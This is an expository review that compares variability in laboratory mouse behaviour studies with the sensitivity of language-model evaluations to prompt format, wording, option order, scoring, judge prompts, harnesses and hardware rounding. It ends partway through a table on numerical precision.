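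The details described so far change how a mouse behaves in a test, but they don't necessarily change a study's conclusion. At four German sites (Mannheim, Heidelberg, Munich and Aachen), Mallien and colleagues studied whether laboratory mice are better off alone or in groups. They expected housing to have a consistent effect across the sites, at least for females.

Each site received 32 male and 32 female five-week-old C57BL/6NRj mice from one breeder. The researchers split litters across the sites, then randomly assigned 12 mice of each sex at each site to live alone and 20 to live in groups of four. They agreed on protocols, test apparatus, testing times and weekly cage changes. They all picked the mice up by the tail, because most laboratories do. All the experimenters were women, and an expert in Mannheim analysed the videos from every site.

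Food, bedding, cage size, background noise and experimenters still differed. Some differences were deliberate, since the team wanted conditions that resembled ordinary practice. Others were unavoidable because one site had no cages of the smaller type, another was short of the larger ones, and a third would have needed new regulatory approval to change cages.

The team expressed each effect of housing as the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, with positive values meaning that mice living alone scored higher. Averaged over sites and sexes, the effects on behaviour were close to zero, at 0.01 for distance moved in an open field and −0.14 for time on the exposed parts of a raised, ring-shaped maze. A reader who saw only one of these averages might conclude that housing makes no difference to the test.

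The results from single sites look quite different. In the ring-shaped maze, females living alone at site 2 spent much less time in the open than females in groups (effect −1.36, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.15 to −0.57). Researchers would ordinarily read this as a sign that isolation makes females anxious. At site 4 the effect was 0.64 in the other direction, though its interval just included zero. Males showed no such difference between sites in this test.

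The clearest reversal was in the swimming test, which measures how long a mouse floats without moving in a cylinder of water. For males, the effect of housing was −0.95 at site 1 and 0.83 at site 3, and neither interval included zero. The paper's text is inconsistent with its stated sign convention about which group floated longer at site 1, but the effects at the two sites were in opposite directions.

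On other measures, the sites differed more in the size of the effect than in its direction. The droppings of mice living alone contained significantly more stress hormone at site 1 in both sexes, at site 4 in males and at site 2 in females. Attacks were most common at site 2, but staff found wounds only at site 4, on 55 per cent of the group-housed males. Mice in one cage there fought so fiercely that staff had to kill one that was badly injured and separate the rest. The team left that cage out of the behavioural results, which is reasonable because its mice no longer lived in a group, but site 4's behavioural results for group housing therefore exclude the group that fared worst.

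Some of these reversals may be less reliable than they look. The analysis of the behavioural tests treats every mouse as a separate observation, but the group-housed mice lived four to a cage, and cage-mates tend to resemble one another. In the body-weight data, the cage accounted for 42 per cent of the variation. Twenty mice in five cages provide less information than twenty independent mice, so the intervals for single sites are probably too narrow, and some of the apparent differences between sites could be differences between a few cages. The study also made many comparisons, and a few would reach significance by chance. The formal tests found fairly strong evidence of disagreement between sites for females in the maze (p = 0.004) and males in the water (p = 0.008), but they also treat cage-mates as independent.

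Scoring was another source of disagreement, and the evidence for this is more direct because the same nests were scored twice. People at each site rated the nests on the spot, and an expert who did not know how the mice were housed rated photographs of them. For females at site 1, housing had little effect on the on-the-spot ratings (−0.29), but in the ratings from photographs, females in groups built much more complex nests (−1.28). The mice can't explain this gap. It could be due to the on-site scorers' knowledge of the housing, differences between raters or the use of photographs. Mallien and colleagues suspect the bedding at site 1, which was so good for building that some mice hardly shredded the cotton provided and used it as a lid.

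They could not trace the other differences to a cause. Sites 1 and 4 used one brand of food and sites 2 and 3 another, but the results did not group by brand, even for body weight. Only site 1 had filters over its cages. The maze and the swimming test were new to sites 1 and 4, whose staff had no previous training in them. Some experimenters owned cats, whose smell may disturb rodents. With four sites and so many differences between them, each explanation is a guess. Only the experimenters' sex can be ruled out, because it was the same at every site.

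Mallien and colleagues conclude that each institution has to find the best housing under its own conditions. That is sensible advice for animal care, but it doesn't much help a researcher who wants a general result. The average effect of isolation over four sites is small and imprecise. For time in the open, its interval runs from −0.64 to 0.37, so the data do not rule out a moderate effect across laboratories in general.

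### Seven laboratories that agreed once the mice were trained

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, had more success with a very different test. It trained mice in seven laboratories in three countries to make a visual decision (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021, *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*). A clamp holds the mouse's head still while its front paws rest on a small steering wheel. A striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earns a drop of sugar water by turning the wheel to bring the patch to the centre. Fainter patches make the task harder.

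All the laboratories built the same apparatus from the same parts list. Software chose the stimuli, delivered the rewards and made the task harder as a mouse improved. The laboratories set standards for the mice's strain, age, weight and diet. They recorded temperature, humidity, noise and the light cycle but did not try to match them.

Of the 206 mice that started training, 140 became proficient, after 18 days on average. The fastest needed 3 days and the slowest 59, and the averages differed significantly between laboratories. The middle half of training times spanned 8 days in one laboratory and 22 days in another. The number of trials per session did not explain the differences.

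Once the mice were proficient, Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues found no significant difference between laboratories in accuracy on easy trials, sensitivity to faint patches or bias towards one side. They also trained a classifier to predict a mouse's laboratory from these three measures. It was right 12 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent when they shuffled the laboratory labels. The classifier did better than chance when they also gave it the laboratory's time zone, so the method could detect a difference if the data contained one.

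This comparison is somewhat circular. To count as proficient, a mouse had to make few errors on easy trials, show little bias and respond to fairly faint patches, and the team then compared the laboratories on nearly the same measures. Mice that did not meet the standard dropped out, and any seven groups will look more alike once members outside the same limits are removed.

The researchers ran two checks that partly answer this. They repeated the comparison with a looser standard, 80 per cent correct on easy trials and no limit on bias or sensitivity, and the classifier again failed. They also moved the mice on to a harder version of the task, in which the patch appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time for a while and then switched to the other. A mouse that notices this should favour the likelier side when it can't see the patch, and the mice did so in every laboratory. On those trials,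 the share of choices to the right changed by an average of 28.5 percentage points between the two conditions, and this shift did not differ significantly between laboratories. The shift is a change within each mouse, like a treatment effect, so the second check bears on whether effects vary between laboratories, which matters to most experimenters, and not just on whether performance levels vary.

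The result comes from one strain and from mice that completed the training. Only 98 of the original 206 mice became proficient in the harder version. The laboratories differed most while the mice were learning, and Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues say this variation would be a challenge for projects that study learning. A drug that slows learning, for example, would act during that phase.

The researchers suggest that the type of task helped make the results reproducible. Earlier failures to reproduce mouse behaviour mostly involved tests that leave the animal free to do as it likes, such as measures of pain or stress, whereas a mouse at the wheel repeats one task over hundreds of trials. The contrast with the housing study fits this idea. But the wheel experiment also involved weeks of training, a selection of successful animals and a computer that recorded the choices, and nobody has varied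 these separately. The researchers say they do not know which parts of their method are crucial.

The researchers also don't know why training times differed, but they suspect that some laboratories had more experience with mice and with vision research. People still fixed the mice in place, watched over the sessions and decided when to end them. The protocol's rule for ending a session was optional. Experimenters ended 5,316 of 10,903 sessions before the rule applied and let the rest continue after it applied.

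One remedy would be to reduce human involvement further. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues propose fully automated training, and *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* considers tests that run in the animal's own cage, so nobody has to carry it to another room. This would remove timing by stopwatch, handling by the tail and perhaps the experimenter's smell, but not the effects of food, bedding and corridor noise. It would also let researchers observe the animals at night. Mallien and colleagues watched for fights after cage changes and during daily checks in the light phase, although mice do most of their fighting in the dark. The researchers hope automated cages will catch the attacks they missed, but they are less sure that a camera could find wounds as well as a person who parts the fur with a cotton swab.

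## How format, wording and order change language-model results

A researcher can send the same text to every language model, with no bedding, tap water or handlers to account for, but still has to choose that text. Most studies of prompt sensitivity vary the text's format (punctuation, capitals, spacing and numbering), the wording of the instruction, or the order of the answer options. A person would treat the two versions in each row below as the same task.

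| Facet | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Format | passage: … answer: … | passage … answer … |
| Wording | Who is the partner of Mario? Choose from: … | Answer the following question: Who is the partner of Mario? … |
| Order | A. Donito B. Lagio C. Luigi | A. Luigi B. Donito C. Lagio |

The format pair comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), and the wording pair comes from *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025). In the order pair, Luigi, the right answer to the same question, moves from last place to first.

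### Colons, capitals and numerals

Sclar and colleagues varied the format of prompts without changing the wording of labels such as "Passage". They changed the separator after each label, the spacing, the capitalization and the numbering of options. They ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks on GPT-3.5, three sizes of LLaMA-2 and two versions of Falcon-7B, all now old models.

Across tasks, the median performance gap between the best and worst of ten random prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Gaps persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions).

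Removing the colons, as in the format pair above, raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent on the task of identifying which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so at 4.3 per cent the model was probably choosing the same wrong label for most passages rather than failing to understand them.

Which format worked best depended on the task. Writing the labels in lower case added 10 points on one task, while capitals added 7 on another. Sclar and colleagues also changed one detail of a format, then a second, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did about a third of the time, as often as it would if the three scores were in random order. Experimenters therefore can't assume that similar formats will produce similar scores.

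The gap between the best and worst formats is a poor measure of typical sensitivity, because it can only grow as a researcher tries more formats. Going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the expected gap by at least 5 points for about 17 per cent of tasks. Sclar and colleagues also tried 320 formats with FormatSpread, an algorithm that looks for the best and worst formats without testing every one in full. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, and LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 88. The two models' answers were scored differently, so these figures are not directly comparable.

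A format that suited one model often did not suit another, which is more damaging for anyone comparing models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points about 14 per cent of the time. In 76 per cent of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Two research groups could therefore publish opposite findings, both statistically significant, because their prompts differed by something as small as a colon.

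Sclar and colleagues object to only some uses of a single format. A developer who builds a product around one prompt mainly needs to know how well that prompt works. But the developer can't fairly claim that the product beats somebody else's model after testing that model only with a format chosen for the product.

### Thirteen instructions and six orders

Habba and colleagues varied several features of the prompt at once. For 7,800 multiple-choice questions, they combined 13 instructions, six ways of numbering the options, seven separators and six orders of the options. They used every combination with and without worked examples, which gave more than 6,500 versions of each question. The models were small: Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and OLMo and Mistral with 7 billion each.

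Because the design is crossed, the researchers could isolate the effect of each facet by averaging over the others. Changing only the instruction moved Mistral's average accuracy by 8 points. OLMo did best when Greek letters marked the options, but Greek letters were only third best for Mistral, so the numbering changed the gap between the two models as well as their scores.

The standard prompt may also be unusual. Mistral's accuracy with it was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts in 35 of 57 subjects. If the standard prompt's scores were random draws from a normal distribution, this would happen in about nine subjects. A score under the standard prompt therefore overstates how well Mistral would do with instructions written by someone else.

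Worked examples consistently narrowed the range of scores, though sometimes only slightly. They made little difference on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, and on the legal questions of a harder general-knowledge test. Some questions were always answered correctly or always incorrectly, whatever the prompt, so prompt sensitivity comes mostly from the rest.

Researchers have suspected for longer that the order of answer options affects results. Alzahrani and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found that changing this order moved models up and down a leaderboard. A model may choose an option partly for its position, and different models may prefer different positions. A test in which the correct answer is often listed first will then favour models that tend to choose the first option.

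Position may also explain the most striking result in *DOVE*. OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, ranged from 1 to 99 per cent depending on the prompt. One of the six answer orders puts the correct answer first in every question. If a particular format makes the model pick the first option regardless of its content, it will score near 100 per cent under that order and near zero under an order that never puts the correct answer first. The two scores need not reflect any difference in ability. No ordinary test puts every correct answer first, so the range overstates the risk of choosing one sensible prompt over another.

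### Wrong answers and wrong marks

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. A common method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and counts the most probable one as its answer, without using a full reply. Another method searches the reply for an exact string. If a new template leads a model to begin with "The correct answer is", the probability of a bare letter at the start of the reply may be a poor guide to what the model would have answered, and the string search may miss a correct answer worded differently.

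To test this, they ran seven models on 12 paraphrased templates. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the results once with the conventional rules and once with a language model (usually Gemini 2.0 Flash) that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional rules ranged from 25 to 90 per cent over the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge read the replies, the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings were also more consistent across templates with the judge. The middle columns below give the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template. The last column comes from human annotators, who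 marked one model's answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates.

| Test | Rank correlation, conventional rules | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same mark under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (4 models) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (4 models) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (4 models) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (4 models) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
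| MATH (7 models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

A judge isn't necessary when the scoring method already accepts right answers in unexpected forms. On MATH, the conventional method could match equal expressions that were written differently, and its results were as steady as the judge's.

This is strong evidence against taking the large spreads reported in 2023 at face value. Sclar and colleagues scored most of their results by comparing option probabilities, the method that did badly here. There is a hint of the same problem in their own data, where the measured sensitivity depended on the scoring method. When they checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, 24 per cent of single format changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, but only 11 per cent did so when they compared probabilities.

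But the claim that prompts hardly matter is stronger than the table supports. Even with a judge, the rank correlation for the four open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was only 0.50. It rose to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues included all seven models. Models that differ widely in ability are easier to rank consistently, as are very different strains of mice, so the higher figure is weak evidence that two similar models would keep their order when the prompt changes.

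When humans marked the answers, 48 per cent of GPQA questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. On MATH, 32 per cent were, although the models' average accuracy and ranking barely changed. Random sampling probably doesn't explain these differences, since the models always chose their most probable token. Average accuracy stays the same when a change of template makes some right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right. Hua and colleagues emphasise how often the marks agreed, which is appropriate for a claim about average accuracy, but the disagreements matter to a researcher who wants to know which particular questions a model can answer.

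Rigid marking may not explain all of the sensitivity, because Habba and colleagues also found it when scoring by meaning. Their software treated the option closest in meaning to the model's reply as its choice, and accuracy still varied by more than 10 points along several facets. A weakness of this method is that it assigns a choice even to a reply that answers nothing. Hua and colleagues also sampled different prompts. They used natural paraphrases, while *DOVE* contains every combination of numbering, separator and order, including some that few people would write.

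Both results can therefore be true. When instruction-tuned models answer questions with a definite answer key under ordinary templates, most of the variation in average accuracy seems to have come from how the answers were marked. Messing's finding that prompts account for only a small share of the variance in scores is consistent with this. The prompt itself can matter more for small models, unusual combinations of format and rankings of closely matched models. Many behavioural experiments have no answer key, so they fall outside this finding.

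### Simulated participants

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante and colleagues (2024) retested earlier claims that certain prompting techniques improve models' reasoning, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or telling the model that it is an expert. They tried several of these techniques on six models of the time and found no statistically significant difference in nearly all cases. The failed replications concerned differences between prompting conditions rather than a level of performance. However, the replications used other models and carefully checked questions, so sensitivity to wording is only one possible reason for the failures.

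Researchers now also use models as stand-ins for people in psychology experiments. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, reconstructed 12 published experiments, including classic work on framing and on trust between strangers, and ran them on ten models. They compared four agent designs: a prompt with no information about the participant the model plays, one with an instruction to act as a participant, one that also gives an age, gender and occupation, and one that adds a life story to those details.

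Their main score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about an effect. These conclusions mostly concern differences between conditions, so a main effect of wording would often leave the score unchanged.

When Liu and colleagues reworded the prompts without changing the information in them, the score changed by at most 8.8 points on a 100-point scale. They report differences of more than 32 points between agent designs and conclude that the wording isn't driving their results. The contrast is less clear in the paper's overall scores, where the largest difference between designs for any one model is about 13 points, for Gemini 3 Flash, and only one other model, Grok 4.1 Fast, has a difference clearly above 8.8. The 32 points may come from a subset of the data. For example, GPT-5 Nano's score on the cognitive studies alone rose from 0.33 with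 no description to 0.64 with a life story.

It is fair to measure the effect of an agent design on a narrow subset of the results, but the effect of rewording should then be measured on the same subset. When both are measured on overall scores, the most disruptive rewording changes scores about as much as the choice of agent design does for most of the models.

Scoring also affects these comparisons. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) present revised scores for the same ten models and four designs, counting only hypotheses that later human studies support and combining the results differently. The largest overall difference between designs for any one model is now about 11 points. Adding an age, gender and occupation improved on the empty design for nine of the ten models in *HumanStudy-Bench*, but for six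 in the revised table. The prompts were not reworded between the two tables, yet a researcher who had adopted demographic profiles because of the earlier scores would now have less reason to use them.

### One creature, six wordings

The effect of wording on current models is clearest in *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), which asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, to imagine a creature from an alien planet and describe it in detail. Three other language models judged each description on ten features, such as symmetry, movement and senses, and gave a point for each feature that differs in kind from what is usual on Earth. For example, a creature that rolls scores a point for movement, but one with six legs does not, because it still walks. Each score is the average across the three judges.

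The researchers then wrote five other versions of the prompt by hand. The table gives the words each version uses for the creature and its home, the average score of the ten models (calculated here from the published scores), and the rank correlation with the original.

| Version | Creature | Home | Average score (0–10) | Rank correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | creature | alien planet | 4.10 | – |
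| A | organism | a planet other than Earth | 6.48 | 0.88 |
| B | creature | another planet | 4.28 | 0.97 |
| C | living being | a planet other than Earth | 5.50 | 0.87 |
| D | creature | alien planet | 4.55 | 0.81 |
| E | creature | alien world | 4.34 | 0.66 |

Version A raised every model's score, by 2.38 points on average, and left the ranking largely intact, which is close to a main effect. Version E barely changed the average but changed the ranking more than any other version. A researcher who checked only for a change in the average would approve version E and reject version A, although A is much safer for comparing models.

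Unlike the rest, versions A and C replace "creature" with a broader term and mention Earth. An organism may be a plant or a microbe, with no head or legs. Mentioning Earth may prompt the model to make the creature unlike anything there. Given another prompt with an explicit request for a creature as different as possible from any on Earth, every model scored at least 8.68, so the models can follow such a hint. Since A and C both include both changes, the data cannot separate their effects. Either way, it is doubtful whether these two versions pose quite the same task as the original, though their author intended them to.

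Before running the test, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen decided to call two wordings stable if their rankings correlated at 0.9 or more and the models' scores differed by no more than one point on average. Of the 15 pairs, only the original and version B met both conditions. The rank correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75.

Some of that disagreement is sampling noise, as they acknowledge, because each model wrote only ten descriptions per new wording. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra under four of the six wordings, by between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Astra led by 0.57 points under version C and by 0.34 under version E. The standard error of such a lead is about 0.6 points, judging by how much these models' descriptions varied under the original prompt, so neither reversal is good evidence that Astra is more inventive under those wordings.

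Noise can't explain the rise under version A, which is far larger than chance would produce in an average of a hundred descriptions. For the rankings, the paper does not report how well two sets of ten descriptions agree when the wording stays the same. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen collected 30 descriptions per model under the original prompt, so they could split these into sets of ten and correlate them, much as the three-laboratory mouse study compared mice tested a week apart. Without this check, nobody can tell how far a median of 0.75 falls below the highest value possible with ten descriptions.

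Ministral 3 14B ranked first or second under all six wordings, and GPT-6 Luna ranked last under five of them. Most of the changes in rank were among the models in between, whose scores were close.

### Judges, and people given the same instructions

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took existing prompts for judge models and wrote four paraphrases of each. For instance, one prompt asks whether a response in a conversation is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". They gave the prompts to five judge models: GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B.

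They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When a judge marked the same answers five times with an unchanged prompt and almost no randomness in its sampling, kappa was 0.89. Across paraphrases of the prompt, kappa dropped to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 according to its main table.

Even the higher figure is a large drop, but random sampling lowered agreement about as much. With an unchanged prompt and the temperature raised to 0.7, a common setting, kappa was 0.39. Repeated trials would average out the sampling variation but not the effect of rewording the instructions.

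Subasic and colleagues had a judge score four models using five wordings of its prompt, and found that whether the wording changed the models' ranking depended heavily on the task. On one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed. On questions about short passages, where the judge had to decide whether an answer was correct, 43.3 per cent of the models' places changed between wordings. GPT-4o ranged from first to third, and a version of Qwen from first to last.

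This is surprising, because each judge was more consistent on correctness than on most matters of taste. A plausible reason is that the four models were nearly equal on the easy factual questions, so a few changed marks were enough to reorder them. The paper doesn't give the models' scores, so this is a guess, but it fits the pattern in the mouse data.

The judge's overall agreement with human raters changed much less than its individual marks. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the correlation between judge and humans differed by at most 0.02 between the default prompt and the best paraphrase. A judge can therefore match human opinion about equally well under two wordings while giving many individual replies different marks. This may be acceptable in a study that reports one correlation over hundreds of replies, but not when the judge decides which single reply passes.

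The paraphrases may not be perfectly equivalent either. A sentence can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful person might also answer the two questions differently. Subasic and colleagues tested this by giving the same instructions to ten professional annotators, who rated 650 items between them and reached a kappa of 0.80. Earlier studies they cite found that paraphrasing guidelines lowered agreement among people by only about 0.09 to 0.11.

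People therefore seem less sensitive to rewording than these judges. If anything, the test was harder for the people, because their disagreements include differences between individuals, while each judge is compared with itself. The size of the gap is less certain because Subasic and colleagues rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1. Kappa can ordinarily fall below zero, so 0.80 and 0.40 may not be on the same scale. The ten experienced annotators are also a small sample, and were probably unusually attentive.

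In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same text-classification tasks with the same changes to the instructions. Both groups shifted their answers when the set of labels or the format of the labels changed. Spelling mistakes and a reversed order of labels affected people less than models.

So a model's sensitivity is not always a defect unique to models. If people also answer differently when the labels change, the new labels have probably changed the question, and an experimenter should treat the versions as different tasks. When a change affects the model's answers but not people's, as with spelling mistakes, the variation is noise to average over.

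### One model, two harnesses

The changes described so far leave a model with nearly the same information and the same opportunity to use it, but a harness can change both. Even a plain question to a commercial chatbot may pass through a harness. Habba and colleagues tested only models they could run themselves, partly because companies may alter a user's prompt in undisclosed ways before the model receives it.

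A recent result shows how large the effect can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, unrelated to ARC-Challenge, and people can solve all of its environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7 per cent on its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on its Provider Adapter harness.

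The Standard harness is meant to be neutral between developers, and the foundation treats its score as the one for like-for-like comparison. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, which is the text available to the model at each step. In a long interactive task, the context grows as moves and their results accumulate, and software has to keep, shorten or drop parts of it. If a model works out a rule early on and the record of it is later lost, the model has to discover the rule again, which good context management can prevent.

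Removing a colon leaves a model with everything it needs to solve a problem, but managing its context determines what it can still use from earlier steps. The 37-point gap therefore reflects a difference in the system under test, and a researcher shouldn't average the two scores as if they came from two paraphrases of a question. The lower score can be compared with other models' scores on the Standard harness, while the higher one describes Astra together with OpenAI's context features. Neither score shows how much another developer's model would gain from its own adapter. Together they show that one model's score changed greatly, but not whether the harness would change how several models rank.

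## What carries over from animal laboratories to prompts, and what does not

An analyst can calculate main effects and interactions the same way whether scores are grouped by laboratory or by prompt. The same calculation would work for schools or hospitals, so it does not show that results from mice and language models vary for the same reasons. The reasons matter because a remedy usually acts on one cause. The table pairs four features of an animal experiment with their closest counterparts in a language-model experiment.

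| Animal experiment | Language-model experiment | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Apparatus | Prompt format | Sometimes a mechanism: a detail of the equipment changes what the score measures |
| Handling | System prompt | Statistical form only |
| Order of tests | Order of items | A mechanism, if the items share a conversation |
| Laboratory | Research group's codebase | Statistical form; the local details differ in kind |

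The seam in the rotarod's sandpaper made a test of balance partly a test of grip. If a program accepts only one exact string as correct, the score likewise partly measures how a model phrases its answers. Equipment can also hide an ability. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives two examples. Dogs did badly on a test in which a container carried a reward to a new hiding place, and researchers first concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the dogs were following the container instead of the reward. Language models often fail at sums with large numbers because of how software splits the digits into tokens, and splitting them from right to left can greatly improve the answers. But not every format effect has an explanation like this, since a missing colon, for example, doesn't obviously obstruct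 anything.

Handling an animal and giving a model a system prompt both come before the test item and can shift every result. However, rough handling affects the animal's body, for example through stress, while a system prompt is more text that the model processes with the question. An experimenter can delete the prompt and start again, but can't undo the handling of a mouse. Findings about picking up mice with tunnels or cupped hands therefore offer no guidance on how to write a system prompt.

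Order effects are more alike in the two settings. Mice that had already been tested affected the cage-mates still waiting, until Chesler moved the tested mice to a holding cage. When a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers stay in the context. Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that these push later answers towards agreement, so the model can seem to have a consistent personality when it is only matching its own replies. Starting a new conversation for each item prevents this.

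A research group tends to reuse its own templates, harness and scoring rules, so its results share any quirks they have. An analyst can treat the codebase as a site, like the laboratory in Edmonton, except that other groups can download it.

### Fresh starts and cheap prompts

A model without memory between conversations can start every trial from the same state, whereas a mouse that has explored a maze can't be new to it again. This makes experiments cleaner but sometimes makes comparisons with people unfair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Lampinen's observation that human participants may receive instructions and practice trials while the models get none.

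Because a model starts fresh with each prompt, the same model can answer every item under every prompt. An animal is usually tested in only one laboratory, so a comparison of laboratories also compares different animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 60 of 100 puzzles under one prompt and 57 under another. If each prompt were tested on a different set of 100 puzzles, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be about 7 points. With the same puzzles under both prompts, most puzzles have the same result both times and add nothing to the difference. If the model solved five puzzles only under the first prompt and two only under the second, the standard error would fall to 2.6 points.

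This only works fully if the same template applies to every item. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of robustness to prompt changes, uses a statistical model that nests the changes within items. One puzzle's third rewording then has nothing in common with another's, so the data cannot show that one style of prompt is better across all items.

Adding a prompt to a study also costs far less than adding a laboratory, so a study can include many more prompts. If laboratories differ by normally distributed amounts, a standard deviation estimated from three of them has a 95 per cent interval from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. A study of three laboratories can therefore show that sites matter, but gives very little information about how much. With 30 prompts, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate.

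Thirty prompts may still contain fewer than 30 independent variations. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) combines three tones with ten persona descriptions to make its 30 variants, so it samples only three tones. Prompts are also so easy to vary that researchers can try dozens of formats and report the one that gives a significant result, a practice Lin warns against.

Trials are also easy to run, and researchers may mistake them for subjects. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 "agents", which were runs of four models, in games that reward anticipating an opponent's moves. Lin objects to counting completions as independent participants because this makes confidence intervals too narrow. A run is closer to a repeat test of one animal than to a new animal. The 2,099 runs support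 conclusions about those four models under the prompts used, but the sample size for a claim about language models in general is closer to four.

### The prompt is also the question

A mouse laboratory has background conditions, such as the air, that aren't part of the mouse's task. A prompt has no such background, because its punctuation and layout are part of the text that sets the task. The apparatus in animal work is more like a prompt in this respect, since a brightly lit maze may be a different test of anxiety from a dim one.

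Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, changed the task's emphasis on purpose. They gave three small open models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One prompt was neutral, and the others drew attention to support, contradiction or missing information. The researchers measured whether a prompt about contradiction led a model to label more pairs as contradictions. They found that prompts can move answers in a particular direction, so a careless paraphrase might introduce a bias.

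Changes in wording that shouldn't matter can still change a model's answers. Lin describes a study by Oh and Demberg (2025) in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models' moral preferences. The dilemmas were the same, so a claim about the models' ethics can't rest on either version alone.

Lin's review also lists among "seemingly trivial" changes one that alters the right answer. In a classic false-belief test, a character can't see what a container holds and is wrong about it. Ullman (2023) made the container transparent, so the character can see the contents. A model that still predicts a false belief shows too little sensitivity to wording rather than too much.

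Rewording a prompt to remove a bias can also change the task. Language models are biased in rock-paper-scissors, so Sohail and colleagues replaced the three words with the letters J, Q and Z. This kept the payoffs the same and removed the bias from the words, but it also made the game less familiar.

### Updates, servers and rounding

An experimenter can save every character of a prompt, whereas no protocol could fully describe the air, noise and smells of an animal room. But the same prompt can still produce different replies, because a company can change the model behind a commercial service without announcing it, and the hardware can affect the reply even when the model stays the same.

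Lin warns that GPT-4 in March may behave quite differently from GPT-4 in September. If a study runs one condition before an unannounced update and the other after it, any change the update causes will look like an effect of the treatment. Not every update matters, though. In one study that Lin cites, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable for about four months and across two versions.

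A model can change while its name stays the same. Sohail and colleagues collected data from August to October 2025. Two of their models had a release date in the name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, but deepseek-chat did not, so a reader can't tell from the name whether all its runs came from one version. Alternating the conditions throughout data collection would spread the effects of any update across all of them. Crabbe's group had no such safeguard against gradual changes in its serotonin knockouts or its laboratory.

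The hardware matters because, when a computer rounds after each addition, adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a model's sums into parts and add these in an order that depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size (how many requests they handle together). A tiny difference can change which token is most probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report two such runs in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. Everything the model writes after that point can differ, even at temperature zero.

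Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. They used three number formats, including BF16, a common format that stores 7 binary digits of each number's fractional part, and FP32, which stores 23. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points.

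| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
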